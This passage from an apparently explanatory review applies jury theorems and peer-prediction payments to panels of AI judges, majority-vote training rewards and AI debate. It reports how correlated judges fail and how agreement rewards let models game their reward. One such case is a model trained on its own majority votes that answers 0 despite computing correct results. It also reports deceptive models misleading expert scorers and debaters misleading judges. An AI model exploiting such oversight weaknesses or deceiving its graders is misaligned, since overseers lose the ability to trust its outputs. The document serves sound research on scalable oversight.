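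Neither study tests the motive for strategic voting that Austen-Smith and Banks identified, which arises when voters want the same verdict but have different signals. In Ali's games, the voters want different outcomes and know all the relevant payoffs. In the benchmark, the voter also sees the other ballots, and it can gain from manipulation only when there are at least three candidates, because an honest ballot is always best with two candidates, known preferences and simple majority.

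*12 Angry AI Agents* (Ersoz, 2026) comes closer to a jury with a shared task. Twelve agents, modelled on the jurors in the film *12 Angry Men*, debated the film's murder case until they were unanimous or had stopped changing their votes. GPT-4o and Llama-4-Scout were each run three times in each of three conditions, and 17 of the 18 runs ended in a hung jury. GPT-4o's jurors changed about one vote per run in every condition. Llama's changed two on average, and six when the prompt told them to weigh all the evidence and update their position if a counter-argument was sound.

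Ersoz attributes the difference between the models to heavier training on human feedback in GPT-4o, but the two models differ in many other ways, and three runs per condition can't separate these causes. The prompt gave each juror biases and arguments to raise in all three conditions, and a starting vote in two of them, so a juror who refused to change its vote may just have been playing its assigned role. The only verdict came from a Llama jury that had received no starting votes. Coughlan's argument for a straw vote depends on jurors having different signals to pool, but every juror here had the whole case file from the start.

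A test with a shared goal would have to give models private signals, a known voting rule and one reward for the group. The coloured-jar experiments already have this structure, but there seems to be no published version with language models. Good results on the standard jars could be misleading, because the papers about them may be in a model's training data, and the model could reproduce the right answer without being able to apply the reasoning to a new case.

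### Two votes' worth of information

The evidence is better on how models vote when nobody gives them a reason to be strategic. Kohli's nine judges came from seven model families and included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the main test, they read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. One hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli took their most common label as the right answer.

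The judges were right about 68% of the time on average. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, practically the same as the best single judge, Qwen3-32B, at 71.8%. To estimate what independent judges would have achieved, Kohli simulated votes in which each judge made its usual kinds of mistakes, at its usual rates for easy, medium and hard pairs, but independently of the others. The simulated panel was right about 94% of the time. (With only two possible verdicts, nine independent judges with 68% accuracy would be right about 87% of the time. A third option helps because wrong votes can split between two labels.)

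Kohli summarises the shared errors as an effective number of votes, using a formula from the survey statistician Leslie Kish. The formula uses $\bar\phi$, the average correlation between two judges' errors, with each error coded as 1 and each correct judgement as 0. If two judges each err on 32% of pairs, they both err on 10% of pairs when their errors are independent and on 19% when the correlation is 0.39.

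The formula comes from asking how much the panel's share of errors varies from item to item. For $k$ independent judges with error variance $\sigma^2$, the variance of that share is $\sigma^2/k$. If every pair of judges has correlation $\bar\phi$, it is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{k}\bigl[1+(k-1)\bar\phi\bigr].$$

The effective number of votes is the number of independent judges that would give the same variance:

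$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi}.$$

Kohli's judges had an average correlation of 0.391, so nine of them amounted to $9/4.13=2.18$ independent votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation would raise this number toward a limit of $1/0.391$, or about 2.6.

Choosing judges from different companies made little difference. Pairs from the same family had correlations of about 0.44, and pairs from different families averaged 0.39. Claude and Gemini had the highest correlation, at 0.60. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.46 and reduced the panel to 1.94 effective votes.

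Even when the judges all agreed, as they did on 319 pairs, they were right only 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges who agreed would almost never have been wrong. When at least one judge dissented, the panel was right 63.1% of the time. Some of the apparent errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, since one third of the pairs came from those on which the human annotators disagreed most. But ambiguity can't explain the whole pattern, which also appeared on RewardBench, where judges choose the better of two responses and the right choice is less open to dispute. There, the nine judges had 1.99 effective votes, and the panel was right 92.7% of the time, compared with 95.5% for the best judge and the 99.5% expected if the judges were independent.

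Two panels with the same average accuracy and effective number of votes can differ in how often their majorities are right. Suppose graders are 80% accurate on four-fifths of answers and 30% accurate on the rest, as in the earlier example of persuasive mistakes. Their average accuracy is 70%, the correlation between their errors is 0.19, and nine of them have 3.6 effective votes. A second group that is 55% accurate on 64% of answers and 97% accurate on the rest has the same average, correlation and effective votes. With 101 graders, the first group's majority is right 80% of the time, and adding more graders won't improve it. The second group's majority is right 90% of the time, and its accuracy approaches 100% as graders are added. A large panel's accuracy depends on how many answers mislead most of its graders, which can't be determined from the average correlation.

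Kohli wrongly credits Austen-Smith and Banks with showing that jury theorems need independence and that correlated voters can do worse than individuals, and also cites them for the claim that extra voters can do harm when errors are correlated. Austen-Smith and Banks studied whether sincere voting is an equilibrium when signals are independent given the state. Meir and Ghalme describe this result as a case where voters with a shared interest depart from their signals through Bayesian reasoning, and Han and colleagues list work on dependent voters separately.

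*A Law of Large Numbers for Weighted Majority* would have been a better source for the point about independence. It notes that Condorcet's theorem as stated fails without independence, and gives the extreme case in which all voters always vote alike, so a panel of any size is only as accurate as one member. A large panel can still succeed without independence, as the second group above shows. The misattribution doesn't affect Kohli's measurements, but it could lead readers to confuse two separate problems. Correlated errors can reduce a panel's accuracy even if every member votes truthfully, and truthful voting can fail to be an equilibrium even if errors are independent.

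### What a split reveals when graders share errors

Shared errors also change a pivotal grader's reasoning, even when graders are equally accurate in both states, so an even split would otherwise carry no information. If some answers are harder to grade than others, an even split suggests that this answer is a hard one.

Suppose nine graders are 95% accurate on easy answers, which make up four-fifths of the total, and guess at random on hard ones. Their accuracy is the same for correct and wrong answers, which are equally likely. A grader who judges an answer correct without knowing whether it is easy or hard should be 86% confident. The other eight would split evenly on about one in 2,800 easy answers and about one in four hard ones. A split therefore makes it almost certain that the answer is hard, so the grader's own judgment is uninformative and confidence should fall to about 50%. If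 accepting a wrong answer is twice as bad as rejecting a correct one, a grader should be at least 67% confident before accepting. A grader deciding alone should vote "correct", but a pivotal grader, whose vote breaks the tie, should vote "wrong".

The split in this example changes the vote by making the grader's own evidence less credible, not by providing evidence about whether the answer is correct. In other cases, the pattern of agreement depends on the state. Balasubramanian's *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* gives a small example with three judges, two of whom tend to agree in one state and disagree in the other. Disagreement between those two is then evidence for the second state, however accurate either judge is alone.

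An Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets, can represent such patterns by giving each pair of judges a parameter for how strongly they tend to agree. Amazon Science's *When LLM judges agree, should we believe them?* reports that this method improves accuracy by 9–14% over weighted majority votes. Kohli, however, finds that established ways of combining votes close at most 11% of the gap between a panel's actual performance and the performance expected if its judges were independent. The two results don't necessarily conflict, since they come from different tasks and Kohli's main methods don't model the dependence between judges. A method that used the correlations closed 21% of the gap on RewardBench, but did worse than a simple majority on another dataset.

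*Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (Shu, 2026) provides the most useful data on split votes. Seven judges, all different from the models that wrote the programs, assessed 3,241 solutions to programming problems without running them. A solution counted as correct if it passed a full set of tests, and 80.4% did. The panel decided 525 solutions, or 16.2%, by four votes to three. It was right on 62.1% of those, compared with 82.4% of all solutions. Any one of the four judges in the majority could have reversed such a verdict by changing its vote, so an average judge was pivotal on about 9% of solutions.

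Shu reports that on one-vote cases the panel rejected 33.7% of the correct solutions, compared with 7.5% on other cases, and accepted 53.6% of the wrong ones, compared with 39.1% on other cases. These rates imply the following numbers.

| Panel's vote | Correct solutions | Wrong solutions | Share that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted by one vote | 275 | 59 | 82% |
| Rejected by one vote | 140 | 51 | 73% |
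| Decided by a wider margin | 2,192 | 524 | 81% |

Altogether, 79% of the solutions in cases decided by one vote were correct, almost the same share as in the other cases. A narrow vote was therefore a sign that the solution was hard to judge, but it was almost no help in predicting whether the solution worked.

Shu gives each judge's accuracy and how often it rejected solutions, which together determine its accuracy on correct and on wrong ones. If judges with these accuracies had voted independently, they would have split four to three on 19% of correct solutions and 49% of wrong ones, and a narrow vote would have been substantial evidence of a bug. The actual judges split four to three on 16% of correct solutions and 17% of wrong ones. The standard formula for a pivotal vote assumes independent errors, so a grader who applied it to this panel would have greatly overestimated how strongly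 a split indicated a bug.

The table also shows that truthful voting was not an equilibrium on this panel, assuming both errors are equally bad and the judges want the panel to be right. Nearly three-quarters of the solutions that the panel rejected by one vote were correct. The adding-up argument that Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich used for quotas therefore implies that at least one judge could have improved the verdicts by approving everything. Requiring three approvals instead of four would have raised the panel's accuracy from 82.4% to 85.2%.

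Most of these judges would have had a reason to approve more often even when deciding alone. Correct solutions were so common that, for five of the seven judges, a rejected solution was more likely to be correct than wrong. When Doubao-Seed-1.6 rejected a solution, for example, the solution was correct 71% of the time. A sincere judge in the position of any of these five would have approved every solution if it knew the pass rate. The judges' votes look informative but not sincere, as we would expect from models that report their impression of each solution without considering the pass rate.

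This panel was too strict, unlike the judges that AICET describes, so model judges don't all err in the same direction. Some of its narrow votes may have been due to chance. Shu took 15 judgements from cases decided by one vote and repeated each five times. In three of the 15, the judge's verdict varied between repeats, even though the settings were meant to make its answers as repeatable as possible.

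Shu also replaced one randomly chosen judge's vote with the result of running a fifth of the tests. This could change the verdict only in the one case in six decided by a single vote. Accuracy rose by 11.2 percentage points in those cases and by 1.8 points over all cases. The panel's effective number of votes barely changed, from 2.61 to 2.57. An average over all cases can easily obscure an improvement limited to so few of them.

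However, no single judge could have reversed most of the panel's errors by changing its vote, because 370 of the 569 errors occurred in cases decided by a margin of three votes or more. The panel accepted 32% of the wrong solutions by at least five votes to two, whereas independent judges with the same accuracies would have accepted only 9% by that margin.

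## What happens when graders are rewarded for agreeing with each other?

A developer can reward graders for being right, individually or as a panel, only on answers that somebody has already checked. When nobody has, a common substitute is to reward each grader for matching the others. This gives graders a reason to vote against their own judgement that is unrelated to improving the verdict. In an odd-sized panel under simple majority, a single vote can change the verdict only when the others split evenly, so a grader who cares about the verdict needs to consider only that case. A grader who earns a bonus for voting with the majority can ignore it, because either vote would then be on the winning side. Their vote affects the bonus only when most of the others vote the same way.

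Crowdsourcing is the most familiar setting. In *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013) describe rewarding workers according to other workers' reports on the same task as a natural solution, since those reports are the only available evidence about the truth. Their examples include image labelling, identifying abusive content and peer grading in large online courses. A company that stops hiring annotators who often disagree with their colleagues creates much the same incentive without paying a bonus.

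Some online juries reward jurors for agreeing with each other. Kleros, an arbitration service that runs on the Ethereum blockchain, draws jurors from people who have deposited its tokens. Jurors who vote against the final ruling lose part of their deposit to those who voted for it. Developers also train language models by sampling many answers to a question and rewarding the ones that match the most common answer.

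### How a bonus can pay for a false report

Suppose the lenient graders from earlier (90% accurate on correct answers and 60% on wrong ones) check answers of which 70% are correct. Of 1,000 answers, 250 look wrong to a given grader, of which 180 are wrong and 70 are correct. A second grader, working independently, would approve 135 of those 250: 72 of the wrong ones and 63 of the correct ones. A grader who sees an error is therefore 72% sure that the answer is wrong, but expects a 54% chance that a truthful colleague will call it correct. If the bonus is for matching that colleague, the grader does better to report "correct".

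Neither reward for accuracy would have this effect here. Reporting "wrong" is right 72% of the time, so a reward for individual accuracy favours it. If three graders shared a reward for the panel's verdict, and both kinds of error were penalised equally, truthful voting would be an equilibrium under simple majority, because an answer with two approvals is 66% likely to be correct and an answer with one approval is only 13% likely to be. The panel is right 87% of the time when all three graders vote truthfully, but 70% of the time when they all approve everything to get the bonus.

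Approving everything is also an equilibrium, because a grader who reports an error when everyone else approves is certain to lose the bonus. It earns the bonus more often than truthful reporting does, since two truthful graders match on 73% of answers, whereas two who always say "correct" match on all of them without having to read any.

Comparing each grader with a larger group helps a little. Suppose an answer looks wrong to one grader and the others report truthfully. The majority of three other graders will approve the answer 53% of the time. With five others the figure is 51%, and with seven it is 49%, so reporting "wrong" then earns more on average than reporting "correct". This happens because a large truthful majority is nearly always right, so matching it is almost the same as being right. But if 90% of answers were correct, an answer that looked wrong would still be 60% likely to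 be correct, and the truthful report would earn less however many other graders there were. A larger group also doesn't remove the equilibrium in which everyone always says "correct".

The same calculation applies to a token jury. Suppose three jurors each deposit one token, and a juror in the minority forfeits it to the other two, who split it. A juror who saw an error and votes "wrong" loses the token if both colleagues vote "correct", which happens 34% of the time. If the same juror votes "correct" instead, they lose it only if both colleagues vote "wrong", which happens 26% of the time. If the colleagues disagree with each other, the juror wins half a token with either vote.

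### Scoring a report by what it predicts

Economists have designed payments, known as peer prediction, that compare graders only with one another but pay most for a truthful report. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004) developed the method in *Eliciting Informative Feedback* with product reviews and seller ratings in mind. A buyer who has a bad experience with a highly rated eBay seller still expects the next buyer to have a good one, so a reward for agreement would discourage the complaint.

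In their method, the organiser treats each report as a prediction about another grader. Let $g(r'\mid r)$ be the probability that a colleague reports $r'$ when this grader's own signal is $r$. A grader who reports $r$ receives, in one version,

$$\ln g(r'\mid r),$$

where $r'$ is what the colleague actually reported. This is the logarithmic scoring rule, under which people maximise their expected score by giving their real probabilities. The graders don't have to calculate anything, because the organiser converts each report into the prediction it implies.

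In the example, a colleague reports "correct" with probability 54% if the grader saw "wrong" and 82% if the grader saw "correct". After seeing "wrong", an honest report has an expected score of

$$0.54\ln 0.54+0.46\ln 0.46=-0.69.$$

A false report of "correct" commits the grader to the 82% prediction, and the expected score falls to

$$0.54\ln 0.82+0.46\ln 0.18=-0.90.$$

The false report still matches the colleague's more often, but it scores worse because the organiser already expects many matches after a report of "correct", and the grader loses heavily whenever the colleague reports "wrong". The organiser can add a constant to make the payments positive. Miller and colleagues' example has an even prior, but a rater who sees a bad signal likewise expects a colleague to disagree 54% of the time, and honesty again pays better under the scoring rule.

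This requires the organiser to know the prior and the graders' accuracies. The graders must hold the same beliefs, care only about their expected payment, and make independent errors given the state. Their signals must also be "stochastically relevant", meaning that different signals lead to different beliefs about what another grader saw. The last condition nearly always holds, but the first may not, because a company grading a new model's answers may have only a rough idea of the prior.

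Even when all the assumptions hold, truthful reporting isn't the only equilibrium. If everyone always says "correct", each grader scores $\ln 0.82$, or −0.20, on every answer, while truthful graders average −0.53. Always saying "wrong" is also an equilibrium, though it scores only −0.78. Dasgupta and Ghosh make the same criticism of earlier peer-prediction methods in general, noting that at least one of these strategies, which ignore the answer being graded, scores higher than truthful reporting.

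### Asking graders to predict the group

Dražen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, published in 2004, doesn't require the organiser to know the prior. Each grader gives a verdict and also predicts what share of the group will give each verdict. Let $\bar x_k$ be the share that actually gives verdict $k$, and $\bar y_k$ the geometric mean of the predicted shares. A grader who gives verdict $k$ receives

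$$\ln\frac{\bar x_k}{\bar y_k},$$

so the method rewards verdicts that are more common than the group predicted. A separate score rewards accurate predictions. If $y_k$ is the grader's own prediction for verdict $k$, that score is

$$\sum_k \bar x_k\ln\frac{y_k}{\bar x_k},$$

which is highest, at zero, when the prediction is exactly right.

The method relies on how a grader's own signal affects what they expect others to have seen. Graders who saw "wrong" expect 46% of the group to have seen "wrong", while those who saw "correct" expect only 18% to have done so. Each grader should therefore expect their own verdict to be more common than the group as a whole will predict.

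Suppose a large group of truthful graders examines one answer. If the answer is wrong, 60% will say so, against an average prediction of 32%, and each of them scores +0.64. If the answer is correct, only 10% will say "wrong", against a prediction of 20%, and each of them scores −0.68. A grader who saw an error thinks the answer is 72% likely to be wrong, so reporting the error scores +0.27 on average, while reporting "correct" scores −0.30.

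The graders must share a prior, though the organiser doesn't need to know it. The method also needs many graders for each item, and Dasgupta and Ghosh point out that its guarantee holds only as the number of graders grows without limit. A company that buys three or five judgements per answer can't afford that many. Jens Witkowski and David Parkes devised a version for small groups in 2012, but according to Dasgupta and Ghosh, graders can earn the maximum reward under it by all blindly giving the same report.

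Prelec's original method also has uninformative equilibria. Suppose everyone ignores the answer, says "correct" at random three-quarters of the time, and predicts that three-quarters of the group will do so. Both verdicts are then as common as predicted and score zero, so no grader gains by being the only one to change their report. The verdict score averages about +0.10 when everyone is truthful, which gives graders some reason to prefer the truthful equilibrium if they can find it.

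### Subtracting the agreement that would happen anyway

Dasgupta and Ghosh's method needs neither a known prior nor a second question. It pays a grader for agreeing with a colleague on the same item and deducts an estimate of how often they would agree on different items. In the simplest version, the payment to grader $i$ for item $j$ is

$$\mathbf 1[r_{ij}=r_{kj}]-\mathbf 1[r_{ia}=r_{kb}],$$

where $k$ is the colleague and $a$ and $b$ are two other items, one graded by each of them. The first term is 1 if the two reports on item $j$ match and 0 otherwise. The second is 1 if $i$'s report on item $a$ matches $k$'s report on the unrelated item $b$. Graders who agree merely because they both approve most things will agree across items just as often, and the deduction cancels the reward.

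Over a batch of items, each of a grader's reports counts once towards a reward and once towards a deduction. In the example, a grader who sees an error and reports "wrong" matches the colleague on that item with probability 46%, while the colleague says "wrong" about an unrelated item 25% of the time. The honest report, "wrong", is therefore worth $0.46-0.25=+0.21$, and reporting "correct" is worth $0.54-0.75=-0.21$.

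When a grader sees an error, it becomes more likely than before that the colleague saw one too, even though the colleague is still more likely to report "correct" than "wrong". The cross-item term removes the general popularity of "correct" and leaves only this change in likelihood. The payment therefore favours honesty at any prior, as long as some answers are correct and some are wrong.

The table compares the payments in the example. The first two columns of figures assume that all the other graders are truthful. The scales differ from row to row, so payments can be compared only within a row. For Prelec's method, the table shows only the verdict score.

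| Payment | Saw "wrong", reports "wrong" | Saw "wrong", reports "correct" | Average if all are truthful | If all always say "correct" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus for matching one colleague | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| Miller and colleagues | −0.69 | −0.90 | −0.53 | −0.20 |
| Prelec | +0.27 | −0.30 | +0.10 | 0 |
| Dasgupta and Ghosh | +0.21 | −0.21 | +0.105 | 0 |

Dasgupta and Ghosh also let graders choose whether to make an effort. A grader who makes no effort is right half the time, and one who makes an effort is right more often. They prove that making an effort and reporting truthfully is an equilibrium if the payments are large enough, and that no other equilibrium pays more. Uninformative equilibria still exist. If everyone always says "correct", the reward and the deduction are both 1, so every report earns nothing, and no single grader can do better by changing their report.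 Graders who all report the opposite of what they saw earn exactly as much as truthful ones. But if there is any chance that a trusted grader, who makes an effort and reports honestly, is assessing each item, truthful reporting becomes essentially the only equilibrium. The organiser doesn't need to know who the trusted graders are.

The payment shrinks as wrong answers become rare. A truthful grader's average per item is

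$$2\pi(1-\pi)(q_C+q_W-1)^2,$$

with $\pi$ for the prior and $q_C$ and $q_W$ for the two accuracies, as before. (The corresponding formula in Dasgupta and Ghosh's paper omits the factor of 2.) In the example this is 0.105. If 99% of answers were correct it would be 0.005, and the organiser would have to pay about 21 times as much per point to justify the same effort. A method that needs no right answers is thus most expensive for checking a system that is nearly always right.

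A more serious limitation is that Dasgupta and Ghosh assume two graders' reports on an item are related only through the truth about it. Suppose half the answers are longer than a page, length has nothing to do with correctness, and all the graders approve the long answers and reject the rest. They always agree on the same item and agree on different items half the time, so each earns 0.5 per item, nearly five times as much as a truthful grader, for hardly any work. The payments could reward language models for shared errors in the same way. Alice Gao, James Wright and Kevin Leyton-Brown raised this objection to peer prediction in 2016 and argued for checking some reports against the truth instead. Dasgupta and Ghosh had dismissed random checks as too wasteful at the necessary scale, so the choice depends partly on how cheaply an employer can establish the truth. Most of these payment schemes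 can also fail when graders agree on their reports beforehand.

### Peer prediction with language models

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, applied peer prediction to models' full written answers, including their reasoning. Several models answer a question. A separate model, called the expert, estimates how likely one model's answer $A_t$ is, both before and after reading another model's answer $A_s$. The model that wrote $A_s$ receives

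$$\ln \Pr(A_t\mid A_s)-\ln\Pr(A_t),$$

added up over the other answers and over all the experts. An answer scores well if it helps the expert predict what other models wrote. As in Dasgupta and Ghosh's method, the subtraction removes whatever the expert would have predicted anyway.

In their training experiment, Qiu and colleagues first lowered the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model by training it on 50,000 deceptive answers. They then used 120,000 pairs of answers to train it to prefer the answer with the higher peer-prediction score. This recovered most of the lost accuracy, even though the expert had only 135 million parameters. Training on the verdicts of a 7-billion-parameter judge recovered less.

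When used to evaluate models, the method also worked best with weak experts. On 80% of questions, an expert with 360 million parameters scored the honest copy of a 3-billion-parameter model above a copy prompted to deceive. Qiu and colleagues explain that an expert that can't solve the problem must rely on the other answers, so a misleading answer harms its predictions more. The pattern also appeared with a model that had learned to mislead through ordinary training on human feedback, so it doesn't depend entirely on prompted deception.

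Stronger experts could do much worse. The correlation between an answer's score and its correctness was 0.19 with a 0.5-billion-parameter expert but −0.16 with a 7-billion-parameter expert, which tended to give wrong answers higher scores. A 7-billion-parameter judge that simply assessed the answers reached 0.24. Across subjects, the correlation between average score and average accuracy ranged from 0.80 in mathematics to about zero in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. Qiu and colleagues recommend testing several experts on questions with known answers and keeping the best, so a developer would still need some right answers, though far fewer than for grading everything.

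Whether honest answers score higher also depends on how many of the other models are deceptive. In one test with four copies of a Llama model and a 7-billion-parameter expert, deceptive answers scored lower than honest ones when one copy was deceptive, but higher when two or three were. With a much smaller expert, honest answers still scored higher when two copies were deceptive, but the results were mixed when three were.

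Qiu and colleagues prove that if the models and experts share a prior, honest answers form an equilibrium with a reward at least as high as any other equilibrium's. They prove an approximate version for large, varied groups with different priors. Their proof assumes that the experts adjust their predictions to how the models behave, but the expert in the training experiment stayed fixed. This difference could matter because, in the grading example, an expert that keeps expecting truthful graders would give a reward of +0.09 per comparison if everyone always said "correct", but only +0.04 if everyone were truthful. Qiu and colleagues trained on a fixed set of scored answers, so the experiment couldn't show whether models that keep generating new answers would drift towards an equilibrium like always saying "correct".

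### The majority answer as a training reward

Training on majority votes uses the agreement bonus without any of these corrections. In test-time reinforcement learning, which Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) introduced in *TTRL*, a model answers each question 64 times. The most common answer serves as the label, and each answer earns 1 if it matches and 0 if it doesn't. The model learns from half of the samples and then repeats the process, so the labels change as the model does.

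Training raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model's score from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024, a difficult high-school competition, and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500, a broader set of problems. On AMC, another competition, a smaller model's average accuracy after training was more than 20 points above what majority voting had achieved before training, so it must have done more than copy its original majority answers. But the 7-billion-parameter model fell from 29.1% to 27.7% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. On MATH-500, the smaller model gained 45 points on the easiest problems but only 17 on the hardest.

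Zuo and colleagues attribute the gains on hard problems to a "lucky hit". Early in training on AIME, the majority label was right only 37% of the time, but 92% of the rewards were right. A weak model's wrong answers are scattered, so most of them differ from the label and correctly receive no reward, even when the label is also wrong. The 92% figure somewhat overstates how well the method works. Suppose 17% of samples give the most common wrong answer, 10% give the right answer and the rest are scattered. Then 73% of the rewards are right, even though the training rewards only a wrong answer.

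A grader that gives only "correct" or "wrong" verdicts can't benefit from lucky hits, because when a label is wrong, every wrong vote matches it. Training then rewards all the wrong votes and none of the right ones, so the rewards are right exactly as often as the labels. If a model approves a particular wrong answer in 60% of its samples, training will tend to make it approve that answer every time. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) states more generally that rewarding a model's most likely answer drives the probability of that answer to 1, whether or not it is right.

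Which answer wins can depend on chance early in training. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *The Race Is Decided Early!*, study questions with single-token answers, such as the letters in a multiple-choice test. Suppose two answers are well ahead of the rest, and let $\zeta$ be the logarithm of the ratio of their initial probabilities. If each answer's score changes independently, the runner-up overtakes the leader with a probability of approximately

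$$1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{\zeta}{\bar\sigma\sqrt{\eta}}\right).$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, $\eta$ is the size of each training step, and $\bar\sigma$ measures the accumulated noise from sampling votes. In one simulation with ten options, the runner-up won 30% of the time. Smaller steps make the initial leader more likely to win, which helps only if the leader is right. In a real network, training on one answer also changes the others, which can shift the advantage from one leading answer to the other.

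Hwang and colleagues tested an extended version on three language models. Their predictions from before training were better at identifying the winning answers than a statistical model fitted to the outcomes. They counted a question as decided once one answer reached 95% probability. In the runs they continued to 300 steps, the winning answer did not change on any of the 1,792 decided questions.

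Training can also reach the equilibrium in which everyone gives the same report regardless of the question. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model after 846 steps of majority-vote training on science questions. Asked how to prepare a sucrose solution, the model correctly calculated that 68.4 grams of sucrose were needed, then gave its final answer as 0. It also derived the right formula for the maximum speed of a wheel and again answered 0. Both answers earned the full reward because all the samples agreed, so the model's reward no longer depended on reporting the results it could evidently still work out.

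This kind of collapse can follow real improvement. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) proposed repeatedly training a model on its own majority votes, on the premise that this would help as long as the majority was more accurate than single answers. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) cites that paper as finding that such training can help at first and then fail as the model learns to exploit its own labels.

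Rising agreement is a poor measure of progress. In *From the Inside Out* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained on AIME 2024, and its answers became consistent with each other much faster when it was rewarded for matching the majority than when it was rewarded for right answers, without a corresponding gain in accuracy. Zuo and colleagues raised the same model's score on that test from 7.9% to 23.3%, so agreement can grow alongside real learning. But a developer who doesn't have the right answers can't tell how much of the agreement comes from learning.

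Several proposed remedies make the labels less crude. *Beyond Majority Voting* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives more weight to answers whose reasoning steps the model was confident about, and reports a relative improvement of 13.1% on AIME 2025. The survey describes other methods that require agreement across related questions or intervene when a previously common answer is about to disappear from the samples. All of these methods still derive the reward from the model's own answers.

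Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, separate two sources of error in majority-vote labels. The first is sampling noise, which arises because a limited number of samples may not show the model's most likely answer. The second is that this answer may itself be wrong. Their method trains more cautiously when the vote is unreliable, which reduces the harm from sampling noise only. It equalled or beat the strongest rival in 24 of 30 comparisons. They conclude that the second error generally can't be identified without outside supervision, because a consistently wrong model produces the same votes as a consistently right one.

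## What does this mean for panels that judge AI debates and grade AI answers?

Some advocates of AI debate hope that a large enough panel of judges would almost never accept a false claim. *Debate*, part of an online textbook on AI safety, anticipates a stage at which debaters can convince people of many new true claims but can't reliably convince them of false ones. It argues that if a large group then voted on each argument, the number of false claims they accept could fall to zero. The textbook credits this idea to a 2024 source by the AI researcher Samuel Bowman. His 2023 talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* presents the same research programme but doesn't make this claim. In the talk, Bowman describes one trained judge, who can leave a debate unresolved if neither side has made a complete case, and warns that people may have blind spots that no training removes.

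Pooling votes would have this effect only under conditions like those of Condorcet's theorem. Judges have to vote according to their own reading of the debate, and judges who read the same debate have to make errors independently. For every false claim, the chance that a judge believes it also has to be below the quota. This last condition is the most doubtful, because all the judges read the same arguments and one of the debaters is trying to mislead them.

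Suppose judges are right in 84% of debates. If each judge were equally likely to err on every debate, a majority vote of nine judges would be wrong less than 1% of the time. Now suppose that one debate in ten contains an argument that misleads 70% of judges, and that judges are 90% accurate on the rest. Their average accuracy is still 84%, but the majority is wrong about 9% of the time. Adding judges doesn't help, as with the persuasive mistakes described earlier.

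Long arguments could mislead judges in this way. *Debate update* describes debates in which one side presents a complicated argument and the other insists that it probably contains a flaw but can't locate it. A dishonest argument may be sound at almost every step, so judges who check a few steps will usually find nothing wrong, as they would with an honest argument. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, by researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, identifies systematic human error more generally as a weak point in both their own case for debate and Anthropic's research agenda.

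### Debate experiments

In the main published experiments, one judge decided each debate. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), judges answered questions about science-fiction stories they hadn't read. Two debaters who had read the story argued for different answers and could show the judge short quotations from it. Most of the debaters came from New York University's debate team. After each round, the judge gave a probability for each answer and decided whether to continue.

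The judges were right in 84% of 154 debates. For comparison, Michael and colleagues ran 96 "consultancies", in which a judge questioned a single expert who argued for the wrong answer half the time. Judges were right in 74% of these. When GPT-4 replaced the human experts, there was no detectable difference between debates, where judges were right 78% of the time, and consultancies, where they were right 80% of the time. GPT-4 often repeated quotations and was poor at defending wrong answers, so it debated weakly but was also fairly unlikely to mislead judges as a consultant.

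More judges could have corrected some of the mistakes in the human debates. Michael and colleagues found that in 38% of these mistakes, the judge had missed a clear argument from the honest debater, which another judge might have noticed. But in 46% the honest debater had failed to use important evidence, and in 13% the question itself was faulty (a mistake could have several causes). Extra votes on the same transcript would do little about the last two problems, although a second judge might have asked a question that brought out the missing evidence. Judges also differed in skill, and the top half were all at least 90% accurate, so choosing and training judges well may help as much as adding more of them.

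Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested debate on nine tasks. A single language model acted as judge and chose an answer rather than giving a probability. Debate led to more accurate verdicts than consultancy on every task. When the debaters had an article that the judge couldn't see, debate also did better than the judge answering alone. On tasks without this difference in information, such as mathematics and logic, it had little or no advantage over the judge alone.

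Several other studies show what affects a judge's accuracy:

- Human judges were better calibrated after debates than after consultancies in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), meaning that their stated confidence was closer to how often they were right.
- Training the judge and the debaters together raised a model judge's accuracy from 73.1% to 77.7%, according to *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*. A judge that saw only the questions stayed at about 67%.
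- Michael's group later found that training debaters to win made non-expert judges still better at recognising the truth, Quanta Magazine reports.
- The judges in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* already held mainstream or sceptical beliefs about the subjects under debate, COVID-19 and climate change. The study concludes that debate helps people assess such claims.
- Most of the benefit came from the critic's first message in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, which tested debates about code and logic. Removing the later rebuttals made practically no difference.

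These results support debate as an aid to a single judge, at least when the debaters know something the judge doesn't. They don't measure what a panel would add. Most of the models used, such as GPT-4, Claude 2 and Gemini 1.5, are several generations old, and newer models may be better at both exposing errors and hiding them.

### Choosing an answer and rewarding the debaters

A debate verdict can be used to answer a question or to train the debaters. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (2025) distinguishes between training methods that make honesty a model's best strategy and checks that catch a model's false statements during use. When a verdict is used to answer a question, it only has to identify the right answer. In training, it also determines which arguments the debaters learn to make. In Anthropic's experiment, for example, each debater's reward depended on how strongly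 the judge preferred its answer to the other one.

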